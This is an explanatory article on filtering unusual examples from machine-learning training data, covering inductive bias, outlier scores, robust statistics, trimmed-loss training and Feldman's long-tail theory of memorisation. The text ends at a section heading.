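# Removing Unusual Training Examples: Does Filtering Outliers Help or Harm What a Model Learns?

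## Unusual training examples, filters and inductive bias

Outlier filtering removes the examples that look least like the others from a machine-learning model's training data. A developer scores every example, picks a cut-off and trains on the rest. Developers filter photographs, medical images and satellite records this way, but by far the largest use is on the web pages that go into language models. Developers usually filter because odd examples are often mistakes, and a model that fits mistakes makes worse predictions on other data. Critics reply that many odd examples are correct, and that a model trained without them will fail on similar cases later. Whether filtering helps depends largely on how much data there is, how reliable the labels are and which filter the developer uses.

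In the simplest setting, a training example is an input with a label, such as a photograph and the word "owl". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the labels. Developers do this so that the model will generalise, meaning it does well on examples outside its training data.

### Many rules fit the same data

The training data alone cannot settle how a model should generalise. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with an unknown function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another in the same range. The function is known to send 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The straight line f(x) = x fits these observations and gives 0 at x = 0. The cubic f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits, since the added product is zero at each observed point, but it gives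 9 at x = 0 (the arithmetic wraps round at 19, as a clock's does at 12). Altogether 19¹⁶ functions fit, about 288 quintillion, and they divide equally among the nineteen possible values at 0.

Most people choose the line anyway. Inductive bias is what leads a learner to do the same. It consists of the preferences that decide which of the many rules fitting the data the learner picks, and it comes from the learner's architecture, training algorithm and regularisation (any penalty on complicated solutions). *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. Linear regression assumes a straight-line relation, and nearest-neighbour prediction assumes that an unseen case resembles the training cases closest to it.

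A learner can prefer some solutions without ruling out others. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes a polynomial with many powers of x whose training objective adds a penalty of γʲwⱼ² for the coefficient wⱼ on xʲ, with γ greater than 1, so that higher powers are penalised more. When the training points lie along a line, countless settings of the coefficients fit perfectly, and the learner settles on the line because it has the smallest penalty. In neural networks, part of the preference comes from the training algorithm. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) points out that gradient-based training, which moves the parameters step by step in the direction that lowers the error, tends to find solutions that generalise well even with no explicit penalty.

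### What a filter changes

Removing an example changes the data but not the architecture, the algorithm or the penalty, so the inductive bias stays the same.

In ordinary arithmetic, the same three points lie on the line y = x. Suppose there is a fourth observation at x = 10, with a value of 16 where the line gives 10. No straight line passes through all four points. The lowest-degree polynomial that does is y = x − ½(x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), which predicts 176 at x = 0, where the line predicts 0. Deleting the fourth point returns the same learner, with the same preferences, to the line. "Protecting the inductive bias" is therefore a slightly misleading phrase for keeping a few examples from overriding the pattern the learner would otherwise choose.

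Whether the deletion was wise depends on where the 16 came from. If somebody copied a number wrongly, the line is right and the filter has saved it. If the function really does jump at 10, the learner has lost its only evidence of the jump. The learner matters too: one with a heavy penalty on high powers would bend only a little towards the fourth point, and would have less need of a filter. (It is possible to draw the boundary wider and treat filter and learner as a single system. The filter then does add a preference, for whatever its score ranks as normal.)

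### Four kinds of odd example

An outlier is an example that a chosen score places far from the rest of the data. That definition leaves open why the example is far away. Imagine a dataset of bird photographs with broad labels such as "owl", "heron" and "gull". Most of the pictures under "owl" show barn owls and tawny owls, but four do not:

- A heron with the label "owl". This is an erroneous example, one that is wrong in itself. Corrupted text is another.
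- The dataset's only snowy owl, correctly labelled. This is a rare example: valid, but of a kind that appears seldom in the training data.
- A blank frame from a camera that fired at nothing. It is irrelevant, since it holds no information about owls or any other bird.
- A gull with a small yellow square in one corner and the label "owl", which somebody slipped in so that the finished model will answer "owl" whenever the square appears. This is data poisoning, the placing of examples in training data on purpose to change what the model does.

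In *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked at the most extreme documents in a large English corpus and found that some were mostly line breaks or spaces and others were lists of nouns with no sentences.

Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, use probability to distinguish three kinds of unusual example. Mislabelling changes the distribution of labels given an input but not the distribution of inputs. An out-of-distribution example has an input that the process behind the dataset would never produce, such as a photograph of a dog among handwritten digits. An atypical example has an input that the process produces with small but positive probability. They conclude that a developer may want to filter out-of-distribution examples but may need to collect more atypical ones. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy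 Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, also separate atypical from mislabelled examples, using two images labelled "lobster" in a standard dataset. One shows a real lobster against a cluttered background, which the model could handle with better feature learning, and the other shows a crab, whose label needs correcting.

A single score can pick up several of these at once. In *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019) ranked images with five outlier scores. Among the worst-ranked were a handwritten 9 labeled as a 3 and images labeled "shirt" that were really T-shirts or dresses. The scores also picked out what the paper calls uncommon submodes, which are valid but rare kinds of example.

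Photographs in the class "owl" fall into groups of similar pictures, such as barn owls from the front or tawny owls in flight. Each group is a subpopulation, and an example that is alone in its subpopulation, like the snowy owl, is a singleton. The long tail is the many subpopulations that are each rare but together make up a large share of the data. According to Vitaly Feldman's long-tail theory, a learner must memorise some of these rare examples to come close to the best possible accuracy.

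### How filters score an example

The most direct filters measure distance. A neural network turns each example into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar examples get similar lists. The filter averages the embeddings of a class to find its centre and scores each member by its distance from the centre, so an example counts as unusual if it doesn't look like its class. Shah, Van Tricht and colleagues (2026), in *Embeddings based Anomaly Detection for Cleaning Global Crop Type Reference Datasets*, apply this to satellite records of fields. They compare each field only with fields of the same declared crop in the same region, because a crop looks different in different climates. They measure each field's distance to the group's centre and its average distance to its nearest neighbours in the group, rescale both to run from 0 to 1, and combine them. Bad points pull the average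 towards themselves, which makes them look closer to the centre than they should. Shah and colleagues therefore compute the centre, drop the farthest points, and repeat until the centre settles. They also stress that whether an example is an outlier depends on the reference set, which the developer has to construct deliberately.

Density filters measure how few other examples lie near a given one. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) fits a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to cleaned-up embeddings and treats examples far from its centre as probable label errors. An isolation forest splits the feature space at random and flags points that only a few splits separate from the rest. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) lists this method under off-topic images and has separate detectors for wrong labels. This division is sensible because a mislabelled photo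 of a heron can look normal, unlike a blank frame.

Another family of methods uses the model's behavior during training to compute a difficulty score, which ranks examples from easy to hard. Seedat and colleagues collect the formulas for the common scores. The simplest is the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, averaged over the passes through the data. For a classifier it is usually −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. A heron marked "owl" to which the model gives "owl" a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, and an ordinary barn owl at 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. The margin is the model's raw score for the recorded label minus its highest score for any other label, so a score of 1 for "owl" against 6 for "heron" gives −5. A forgetting count is the number of times the model gets an example right and then, later in training, gets it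 wrong. All three scores treat an example as unusual when the rest of the data leads the model away from the example's label. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, list some of the reasons this can happen, such as rare features, poor image quality, or data that do not suit the task.

Self-influence gets at the same thing by leaving the example out. The memorisation score is how much more often a model labels an example correctly when that example was in its training data than when it was left out:

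mem(i) = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i)

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. Suppose that models trained with the snowy owl label it correctly 95% of the time, and models trained without it 10% of the time. Its score is then 0.85. A typical barn owl, at 99% and 98%, scores 0.01, because models can learn the same thing from hundreds of other barn owls. "Correct" in the formula only means matching the recorded label, so the mislabelled heron also scores high. Models trained on the wrong label reproduce it, while models trained without it answer "heron". Calculating the scores exactly would require retraining for every example. Usynin and colleagues describe an estimate by Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang that takes less computation, because each training run leaves out a random batch of examples and so contributes to many scores. It still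 takes hundreds or a few thousand runs on a large dataset.

For text without labels, the standard score is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities, so if every token has a probability of 1/20, the text has a perplexity of 20. In the usual procedure, as Seo and colleagues describe it, a developer trains a small reference model, scores every document and discards those with scores farthest from the median in either direction. The procedure therefore treats text that is too predictable, such as endless repetition, as unusual, along with text that is too strange.

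Seo and colleagues' own filter does not use a language model. It looks up how common each token is in the corpus, calculates the average and spread for each document, and drops documents whose values are far from the median. In one test, they mixed Chinese encyclopedia text into an English corpus. When the Chinese text amounted to 1% of the English, the filter flagged nearly all of it as noise. Above 20%, it flagged about 10% of the Chinese text, no more than random selection would have. The Chinese articles were equally good in both cases, and only their proportion had changed. Seo and colleagues see this as an advantage of the filter, because they argue that a model cannot learn a language from such a small amount of it.

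A quality filter is a rule or classifier that keeps web documents resembling a trusted reference set, such as Wikipedia, books or good question-and-answer text. In the method described in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025), the developer embeds documents from the reference set and from the web crawl, trains a simple classifier to tell the two apart, scores the crawl with it and keeps the top-scoring fraction.

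The score of an optimal classifier rises with the ratio p_ref(x)/p_web(x), the document's probability under the reference set divided by its probability under the crawl. The filter therefore favours documents that look like the reference set and unlike the web. A document with probabilities 0.004 and 0.001 has a ratio of 4 and scores higher than one with 0.01 and 0.01, which has a ratio of 1, even though the second is more typical of the reference set. A quality filter is not strictly an outlier filter, since it can discard the most common kind of page and keep a rare one. It may still remove rare text when the reference set has nothing similar.

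### Cut-offs, and what happens to a flagged example

A score only ranks training examples, so filtering them also requires a threshold. Seedat and colleagues remark that many methods are published without an explanation of how to choose it.

One option is to use a fixed distance as the cut-off. *TuneAhead* (2026), a method for predicting how well a language model will do after further training, counts texts as outliers if their embeddings lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. The standard deviation (σ) here is the root-mean-square distance from the mean, so squared distances average σ². Each outlier's squared distance exceeds 9σ², so fewer than one in nine texts can be outliers, whatever the data. Shah and colleagues let the cut-off vary with the data. They flag a field when its score exceeds the group's median by more than four times the median absolute deviation (the typical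 distance of a score from that median), and they never flag more than 10% of a group.

Language-model developers more often fix the share of data to keep. Seo and colleagues discard half the corpus in their main experiments, far more than would ordinarily be called outliers. A fixed share also removes as much from a clean corpus as from a noisy one. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a large collection of openly licensed text, filters its web pages more cautiously, using a quality classifier with an extremely low threshold to remove only the noisiest. These methods are all forms of data pruning, which means training on a chosen part of a dataset and discarding the rest. Pruning can also remove the easiest examples, which are treated as redundant.

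Flagged examples are most often deleted, but a gentler option is to down-weight them. Training normally minimises the sum of the losses on all examples. Down-weighting first multiplies each loss by a number between 0 and 1, and deletion is the special case of 0. In their default setting, Shah and colleagues lower the weight only for fields that the threshold has already flagged. The weight of a flagged field stays at 1 until its combined score passes 0.975, then falls steeply. If unflagged fields could also be down-weighted, the oddest field in every group would lose weight, even in a group with no errors. Under down-weighting, the snowy owl, the heron and the planted gull all keep some influence on the model.

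Relabelling keeps the input and changes the answer. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) includes a relabelling procedure for two-class problems. The Rashomon set is the collection of models that perform about equally well on a task, and an outlier is, roughly, a point that few or none of them get right. The procedure flips the label of each outlier in the training data. On the birds, a version for many classes would turn the mislabelled heron into a useful picture of a heron, which neither deletion nor down-weighting can do. Relabelling is also the riskiest of the three if the filter is wrong. If all the good models mistook the snowy owl for a gull, relabelling would change the correct label on the dataset's only snowy owl to "gull".

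## The case for removing unusual examples

The argument for filtering starts with the fact that a model uses the same parameters for all its predictions, so changing them to fit a wrong example also changes its predictions for right ones. Statisticians worked this out for straight lines long before anyone trained a large neural network, and the effect is still easiest to see with a line.

### One wrong value in ten

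If a clerk records ten points on the line y = x, for x from 1 to 10, but types the last y as 100 instead of 10, least squares fits a line of about y = 5.91x − 18. Least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, chooses the slope and intercept that minimize the sum of squared residuals, where a residual is the recorded value minus the line's value. The fitted line predicts −12 at x = 1, where the recorded value is 1, and 35 at x = 9, where the recorded value is 9. Deleting the tenth point restores y = x.

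The line tilts because the errors are squared. On the line y = x, the nine good points add nothing to the sum of squared errors and the bad one adds 90², or 8,100. The tilted line lowers the sum to about 5,300, but it misses every good point.

If the clerk typed correctly and y really jumps at x = 10, deleting the point removes the only evidence of the jump, as in the earlier example with four points. But keeping it doesn't help much either, because a straight line can't fit a jump. The least-squares line gives 41 at x = 10, so it misses the jump and also gets the other nine points wrong. With a learner this rigid, a single odd point distorts the fit whether or not it is genuine. If it is genuine, the remedy is more observations near x = 10 and a more flexible learner.

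### Robust statistics

*John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* (Huber, 2002) credits Tukey with recognizing that standard methods can fail when data depart from their assumptions by too little to notice. *Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1973) recounts his example, in which most measurements follow a bell curve but a small fraction come from one three times as wide. When that fraction is 10%, the ordinary average is only about 70% efficient, meaning that it needs 100 observations to match the precision that the best method gets from 70. A trimmed mean, which drops the top 6% and bottom 6% of values before averaging, stays above about 95% efficiency at every fraction from zero to 10%. Trimming therefore loses little precision on clean data and can be much more precise than the ordinary average on contaminated data.

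Hampel also collected figures on how often real data contain gross errors, such as misplaced decimal points or measurements of the wrong thing. A spot check of medical records at one clinic found a gross error rate of 8–12%, and a study of earthquake readings found that 5% were certainly errors and another 2% were suspected errors. Hampel concluded that 5–10% was normal.

The breakdown point measures how much bad data a method can tolerate. *Least Median of Squares Regression* (Rousseeuw, 1984) defines it as the smallest share of observations that must be replaced with arbitrary values to push the estimate arbitrarily far away. For least squares it is 1/n, where n is the number of observations, because a single bad value is enough, such as a million typed in place of 100. The highest possible value is 50%, because beyond that no method can separate the good data from the bad.

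One old remedy minimises the sum of the absolute residuals instead of their squares. On the ten points this gives y = x, whatever the last y is, but it fails when the error is in x. If the clerk types the last x as 1000 and gets y right, the flat line y = 5 has a total absolute error of 25, far below the true line's 990. Rousseeuw's method minimises the median of the squared residuals. With either typing error, nine of the ten residuals on y = x are zero, so the median is zero and the tenth point has no effect.

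The founders of robust statistics were cautious about deleting outliers. According to Huber, Tukey would have preferred to reduce the influence of extreme values without dropping them, and advised people to run both classical and robust methods and think hard when the results differ. Hampel thought it better to set outliers aside and treat them separately than to throw them away.

Hampel also noted that robust methods do not apply when the goal is to find the average of a population that really does vary enormously, such as incomes, because the extreme values are part of that average. Much of the disagreement over filtering is about whether training data resembles this case. Robust methods estimate the pattern in the bulk of the data, which is the right target if the rest is error. A developer who wants a model to work on everything its users bring has a target more like the average income.

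### Iterative trimmed loss

A line through ten points has an obvious culprit, but a neural network with thousands of training images does not. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, turned the robust approach into a procedure that works with almost any model. It tries to find the parameters and the subset of examples that together give the smallest total loss, for a subset of fixed size. Searching every subset is infeasible, so the procedure alternates:

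1. Train the model on all the examples.
2. Compute the loss of every example under the current model.
3. Keep a fixed fraction α of the examples, those with the lowest losses.
4. Retrain on the kept examples, and go back to step 2 for a set number of rounds.

An example dropped in one round can return in the next, because step 2 covers the whole dataset each time. On the ten points with α = 0.9, the first fitted line is off by 59 at the tenth point and by at most 26 at any other. The procedure drops the tenth point, the second fit is y = x, and nothing changes after that.

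The procedure depends on bad examples having high losses under the first model. Shen and Sanghavi found this was true early in training for image classifiers, even when 40% of the labels were wrong, so they cut the first rounds of training short. For linear models, they also proved that the distance to the true parameters at least halves each round, apart from a noise term, if the share of clean examples is above a threshold and α is below that share.

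Deleting the points with the largest residuals can fail when the bad examples cluster together. Rousseeuw generated thirty good points along y = x + 2, with x between 1 and 4, and added a cluster of twenty bad points around x = 7, y = 2. Least squares gave y = −0.47x + 5.62. The centre of the bad cluster lies only 0.33 from that line, while a good point at x = 4, y = 6 lies 2.26 from it, so deleting the largest residuals would remove good data. Least median of squares gave y = 0.97x + 2.09, close to the true line.

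Shen and Sanghavi tested their procedure by corrupting labels in two standard image datasets, a 5% subset of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). Random errors replace a label with any wrong one, while systematic errors always change a given class to the same wrong class. They set α five percentage points below the true share of clean examples. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for some of their settings.

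| Dataset and type of error | Clean share | Trained on everything | Trimmed | Trained on clean examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random | 90% | 92.5 | 92.4 | 93.2 |
| MNIST, random | 50% | 88.6 | 90.2 | 92.1 |
| MNIST, systematic | 60% | 66.7 | 85.0 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 90% | 86.1 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 50% | 64.7 | 82.5 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-10, systematic | 60% | 62.0 | 81.0 | 90.1 |

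The case for removal looks very good on CIFAR-10, where wrong labels on a tenth of the images lowered accuracy by 5.6 points and trimming recovered 4.2 of them. On MNIST, the same share of random errors lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, and trimming recovered nothing. With 10% systematic errors on MNIST, setting the cut-off α fifteen points too low gave 90.6%, worse than the 92.4% from training on everything. A simpler filter that dropped the images farthest from the centre of their class did little. It reached 70.3% in the 60% MNIST setting, against 85.0% for trimming.

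All these experiments used examples that had been made wrong on purpose. Shen and Sanghavi also analysed mixtures in which several true relations hold, each for part of the data. Suppose that 70% of the points follow one line and 30% follow another, with no errors. If α is below 70% and the first fit is near enough to the majority's line, the procedure converges towards that line, and the minority's points end up with high losses. Shen and Sanghavi saw something similar with an image generator trained on 80% handwritten digits and 20% pictures of clothing. Ordinary training produced a model that drew both, but after five rounds of trimming it drew only digits. The clothing pictures had nothing wrong with them and counted as bad data only because the experimenters wanted digits.

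### Deleting hard examples from a document model

A more recent argument is that even correct examples can do harm if they are too hard. In *PP-DocBee2*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a Baidu model that answers questions about images of documents such as contracts and financial reports. They wanted training data that were accurate and moderately difficult. They suggest that very hard outliers may disturb what a model has already learned well, so that it gives wrong answers to questions it would otherwise get right.

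Huang and colleagues used a larger pretrained model to compute the loss of each example, then deleted every example whose loss exceeded μ + nσ, where μ is the mean loss, σ is the standard deviation and n is between 1 and 3. This rule keeps very easy examples, which have low loss. They filtered roughly 5 million examples this way, trained a model with about 3 billion parameters on those that remained, and tested it on 1,196 images.

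| Training data | Overall (of 1,196) | Printed text (of 656) | Tables (of 358) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla model | 794 | 533 | 223 |
| Unfiltered | 812 | 522 | 239 |
| Filtered at 3σ | 832 | 533 | 250 |
| Filtered at 2σ | 845 | 536 | 256 |
| Filtered at 1σ | 836 | 536 | 247 |

The printed-text column fits their argument best. The vanilla model, which appears to be the starting point before the new training, scored 533. Training on unfiltered data lowered the score to 522, and filtering brought it back to 533 or more, as one would expect if hard examples were disturbing a skill the model already had.

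The evidence is still thin. Huang and colleagues report no repeated runs, and if each image counts as right or wrong, the random choice of test images alone gives each overall score a standard error of about 16 images. Comparisons on the same images are less noisy, but the three filtered scores are still too close to rank. The paper also doesn't report how many examples each cut-off removed. If the losses followed a bell curve, as Huang and colleagues assume, the 3σ filter would have removed about 0.13% of the data, or fewer than 7,000 examples, which seems very few for a gain of 20 images. Real losses probably have a longer upper tail, so the filter may have removed more. They didn't compare this with removing the same number of examples at random, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from choosing the hard ones, and nobody checked how many of those were errors.

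### What odd examples do to a neural network

The argument also requires unusual examples to influence a network out of proportion to their number. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) give the best evidence that this can happen. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, recorded the loss of every image at every step, and looked at the images whose loss had just risen or fallen the most. These images formed pairs of opposing groups, such as planes against a bright sky and other things against a bright sky. A parameter change that strengthens the link from "sky" to "plane" lowers the loss on the first group and raises it by a similar amount on the second.

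In Rosenfeld and Risteski's explanation, a network early in training has no good features for telling a plane from a bird, but it can detect a large patch of blue, so it uses that. Training settles into a balance between the two groups. As the network becomes more sensitive to its inputs, a small step in either direction changes its output for sky images more, and the losses of the two groups swing further in opposite directions. Eventually the swings are big enough to make the loss on the whole dataset spike, after which the network relies less on the sky. They found the same pattern in several kinds of image network, and in text, where a colon might be followed by "the" or by a new line.

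This shows that a few examples can steer training, but not that deleting them would help. The images are valid and correctly labelled, and a network has to get them right eventually. Rosenfeld and Risteski suggest that the swings are useful because they push the network away from easy features that may not generalise. When they trained a network in steps so small that the swings did not occur, the features for these signals kept growing. A filter also could not always find such examples in advance, because the opposing groups appeared even when a small network learned a smooth curve from evenly spaced points, none of which was an outlier in the ordinary sense.

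The case for filtering is stronger when the unusual examples are unwanted by definition, as they are when training outlier detectors, which learn what normal images look like and flag the rest. Tsai and Peng (2023), in *Image Outlier Detection Without Training using RANSAC*, trained ten kinds of detector on images from a single class. They measured success by the probability that a detector ranks a random outlier as odder than a random normal image, so 0.5 is chance. Detectors trained on clean images mostly scored between 0.91 and 0.98. Scores fell when images from other classes contaminated the training data, in one case to about 0.53 at 40% contamination.

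Tsai and Peng's filter needs no training. It draws a small random sample of images and measures how similar every image in the dataset is to its nearest neighbour in the sample. It repeats this many times and records each image's lowest similarity. If at least one sample contains no outliers, the outliers will look unlike everything in it and get a low score. With 10% outliers and samples of 20 images, about 12% of samples contain no outliers, so 24 samples give a 95% chance of at least one without any. With 40% outliers, it would take about 82,000 samples. A second stage repeats the comparison with samples drawn from the images more likely to be normal.

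At 40% contamination, keeping the best-scoring 60% of images improved all ten detectors, raising one from 0.53 to 0.85. At 10% contamination, keeping the best-scoring 90% also improved all ten. Keeping only the best-scoring half, which discards many normal images too, made five of the ten worse than no filtering.

Filtering may also make a model more resistant to adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly so that the model misreads them. In *Less is More*, Liu, Chen and Chen (2018) trained a digit classifier, deleted the training images on which it had little confidence in the recorded label, and trained again. The more images they deleted, the larger the alterations an attacker needed. However, accuracy on unaltered photographs of house numbers fell from 94.3% to 89.4% when they deleted 30% of the training images. They did not compare this with deleting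 a random 30%, so part of the fall may come from having less data. They argue that odd examples push out the boundary of what the model accepts as a given digit, which helps it read unusual handwriting but also lets in altered images.

### Benign overfitting

The main counterargument to removing unusual examples is that a large network can fit one while leaving its other predictions almost unchanged. This is called benign overfitting. The model reproduces even the errors in its training data but still predicts well on new data.

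The ten points show how benign overfitting can happen and how it can fail. Suppose a learner fits a line plus a separate correction at each recorded x, which changes the output only at that x. Infinitely many combinations then fit all ten points exactly, including the 100. If the learner minimizes the total size of the corrections, it fits y = x with a single correction of 90 at x = 10, and it predicts 1.5 at x = 1.5. If it minimizes the sum of squared corrections, it fits the least-squares line again, with a correction at every point, and it predicts −9 at x = 1.5. The two learners have different inductive biases, and only the first overfits benignly.

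Real networks can behave like the first learner. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on equations such as a ∘ b = c, where ∘ is an operation like addition or division modulo 97, and tested it on equations they had left out. In one experiment they replaced the answers to up to 3,000 training equations with answers from other equations. The network could have ignored the wrong answers and learned only the rule, but every time it reached 100% accuracy on the training data, including the wrong answers.

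Up to 1,000 wrong equations made little difference to accuracy on the held-out equations, even though the full table of addition modulo 97 has only 9,409. With 2,000 or 3,000 wrong equations, accuracy fell significantly, and the network needed a larger part of the table before it generalised at all. Power and colleagues also found that weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, more than halved the number of equations the network needed compared with most other changes to training. Their results suggest that benign overfitting is easier when correct examples are plentiful and the learner strongly prefers simple rules.

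The type of error also matters. Random errors partly cancel out, so they do little to change the general rule a network learns. Systematic errors all point the same way, so fitting them means learning a false rule. In Shen and Sanghavi's MNIST tests, a network trained with half its labels randomly wrong still reached 88.6% accuracy, but one with 40% systematic errors reached only 66.7%. On CIFAR-10, however, even 10% random errors hurt accuracy considerably. Data poisoning also adds a consistent pattern to the training data, planted deliberately to cause harm.

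Even when a bad label affects only nearby predictions, those predictions are still wrong. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the most similar training example. If its classes are well separated and 10% of its labels are randomly wrong, it will get about 10% of new cases wrong. A network can do better by drawing on many neighbours, but in a sparse region there may be only one. The network would probably classify a new photograph that closely resembles the mislabelled heron as an owl.

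The reply also depends on training long enough to fit the unusual examples. Huang and colleagues trained for 16,000 steps with batches of 32 on each of at most eight processors, which works out to less than one full pass through their 5 million examples. Their model saw most examples at most once and had little chance to memorise them. Hard examples could still have shifted the shared parameters, with no local fitting to contain the effect. How far this applies to language models, which see most of their pretraining text only a few times, depends partly on their size, and the pretraining experiments test it directly.

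## The case for keeping unusual examples

Benign overfitting at best makes odd examples harmless. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that a learner often has to fit them, including ones that turn out to be useless, to come close to the best accuracy its data allow. Feldman wanted to explain why image classifiers usually reach 95–100% accuracy on their training data even when they get only 50–80% of new images right. Fitting the training data less tightly, as traditionally advised, can greatly reduce accuracy. In one comparison that Feldman cites, a training method that limits the influence of each example to protect privacy reached 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, while ordinary training of the same model reached 92.8%.

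### Feldman's model

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, or kinds, whose frequencies are unknown. In the simplest version, all members of a kind are identical, so a model gets either all of them right or none. A learning problem arises in three steps:

1. Each of N kinds gets a frequency at random from a list of possible frequencies. A rescaling then makes them add up to 1.
2. Each kind gets a correct label, independently of its frequency.
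3. The learner receives n labelled examples, which turn up in proportion to the frequencies, and has to label new examples from the same source.

The best strategy is to repeat the recorded label for every kind in the training data and make the most probable guess for the rest. Feldman's theorem gives the price of failing to fit the singletons, the kinds that turned up exactly once. For any learner,

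expected error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons that the trained model mislabels)

with

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a kind and E is the average over the possible frequencies. A kind with frequency α has probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ of appearing exactly once in n examples, so τ₁ is the average frequency of the kinds that appeared exactly once. It is also the average increase in error rate from mislabeling one of these kinds. If snowy owls make up one in 50,000 future photographs, a model that mislabels all of them makes one extra mistake per 50,000 photographs. The full theorem has similar terms for kinds that appeared two, three or more times.

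The bound holds for every learner, and a filter followed by ordinary training counts as a learner. A filter that deletes the only snowy owl therefore adds τ₁ to the error on average, unless the model can learn to classify snowy owls from the other owls, in which case it can fit the example without memorising it. Feldman introduced the memorisation score to make this distinction precise, and proved that its average over the training set equals the gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data. A classifier with 100% accuracy on its training data and 75% on new data has an average score of about 0.25, so it must have memorised many labels.

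### Useful and negligible kinds

If a training set of n photographs contains one snowy owl, snowy owls might make up about one in every n future photographs, which would make fitting that example useful, or one in every 100n, which would make fitting it almost worthless. A learner can't distinguish these cases from the data, so it has to fit both kinds of example to get the benefit of the useful ones.

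The value of fitting a singleton then depends on the mix. Suppose that every rare kind has a frequency of either 1/n (useful) or 0.01/n (negligible). For large n, a useful kind turns up exactly once with probability 0.37 and a negligible kind with probability 0.0099. If there are equally many of each, τ₁ is

(0.37 × 1/n + 0.0099 × 0.01/n) / (0.37 + 0.0099) ≈ 0.97/n

because nearly all the singletons come from useful kinds. Adding more negligible kinds changes this:

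| Negligible kinds per useful kind | Singletons that come from useful kinds | τ₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 0.97/n |
| 100 | 27% | 0.28/n |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.014/n |

In the middle row, almost three quarters of the singletons are nearly worthless, but the best strategy is still to fit them all, because in this model storing the label of one kind never spoils the prediction for another. In the examples of the last section, fitting an odd point often made other predictions worse. With 50,000 training examples, 0.28/n is one mistake in about 180,000 new cases. If fitting the average singleton causes more mistakes than that on other kinds, the learner should leave the singletons out. The argument for keeping unusual examples therefore weakens as the share of negligible kinds grows, and it weakens sooner for learners that cannot fit one example without disturbing the rest.

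Feldman gives an extreme case, in which half the data come from kinds of frequency 1/n and half from kinds of frequency 1/n². A learner given the true frequencies could ignore the rarer kinds and lose at most 1/n in accuracy. If a learner is given only the list of possible frequencies and fits only half its dataset, its accuracy is more than 13 percentage points below the best possible.

The theory also depends on some kinds being moderately rare. Feldman proves that if every kind is either fairly common or extraordinarily rare, ignoring singletons barely reduces accuracy. For example, suppose there are 50,000 training examples, a tenth of them from extremely rare kinds, and every kind is expected to appear either less than 0.00001 times or more than about 27 times. A learner that fits none of the singletons then loses at most 0.002 percentage points of accuracy, even though they make up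 about a tenth of its data.

### The cost under a Zipf distribution

Real data seem to have many kinds of example between the common and the very rare. Feldman points to a set of photographs in which people had labelled the sub-types within each class, such as buses seen from different angles. The frequencies of these sub-types formed a long tail. A standard model of such a tail is the Zipf distribution, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on.

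Feldman works out a case with 50,000 kinds of example and n = 50,000 training examples. The most common kind should appear about 4,400 times, the 4,400th most common about once, and the rarest about 0.09 times. About 17% of the training examples are singletons, meaning the only examples of their kind in the training set. The expected frequency of a singleton's kind in the population, τ₁, is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common classes, the best possible error is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit the singletons has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

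Multiplying 0.47 by 17% gives 8 percentage points of added error, slightly more than Feldman's 7. The difference comes from lucky guesses, since a learner that guesses among ten classes is right a tenth of the time, which reduces the added error to 7.2 points. Feldman's figures for two classes fit the same calculation. Half the guesses are right, so the added error is 4 points, on top of a best possible error of 8.5%.

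The loss in accuracy shrinks as the dataset grows, because fewer kinds of example appear only once. Feldman also considers a learner whose memorisation scores cannot exceed 0.5. With 5,000 kinds and ten classes, this limit lowers accuracy by 3.5 points at 10,000 examples and 1.5 points at 50,000. The same calculation implies that the loss is larger for smaller groups within a dataset.

The accuracy of these percentages depends on how well the assumed distribution matches real data. Nobody knows all the kinds of examples in a real dataset or how often each occurs, so Feldman and Zhang (2020) acknowledge in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that the theory cannot be verified directly, and they test its predictions instead.

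### Singletons with wrong labels

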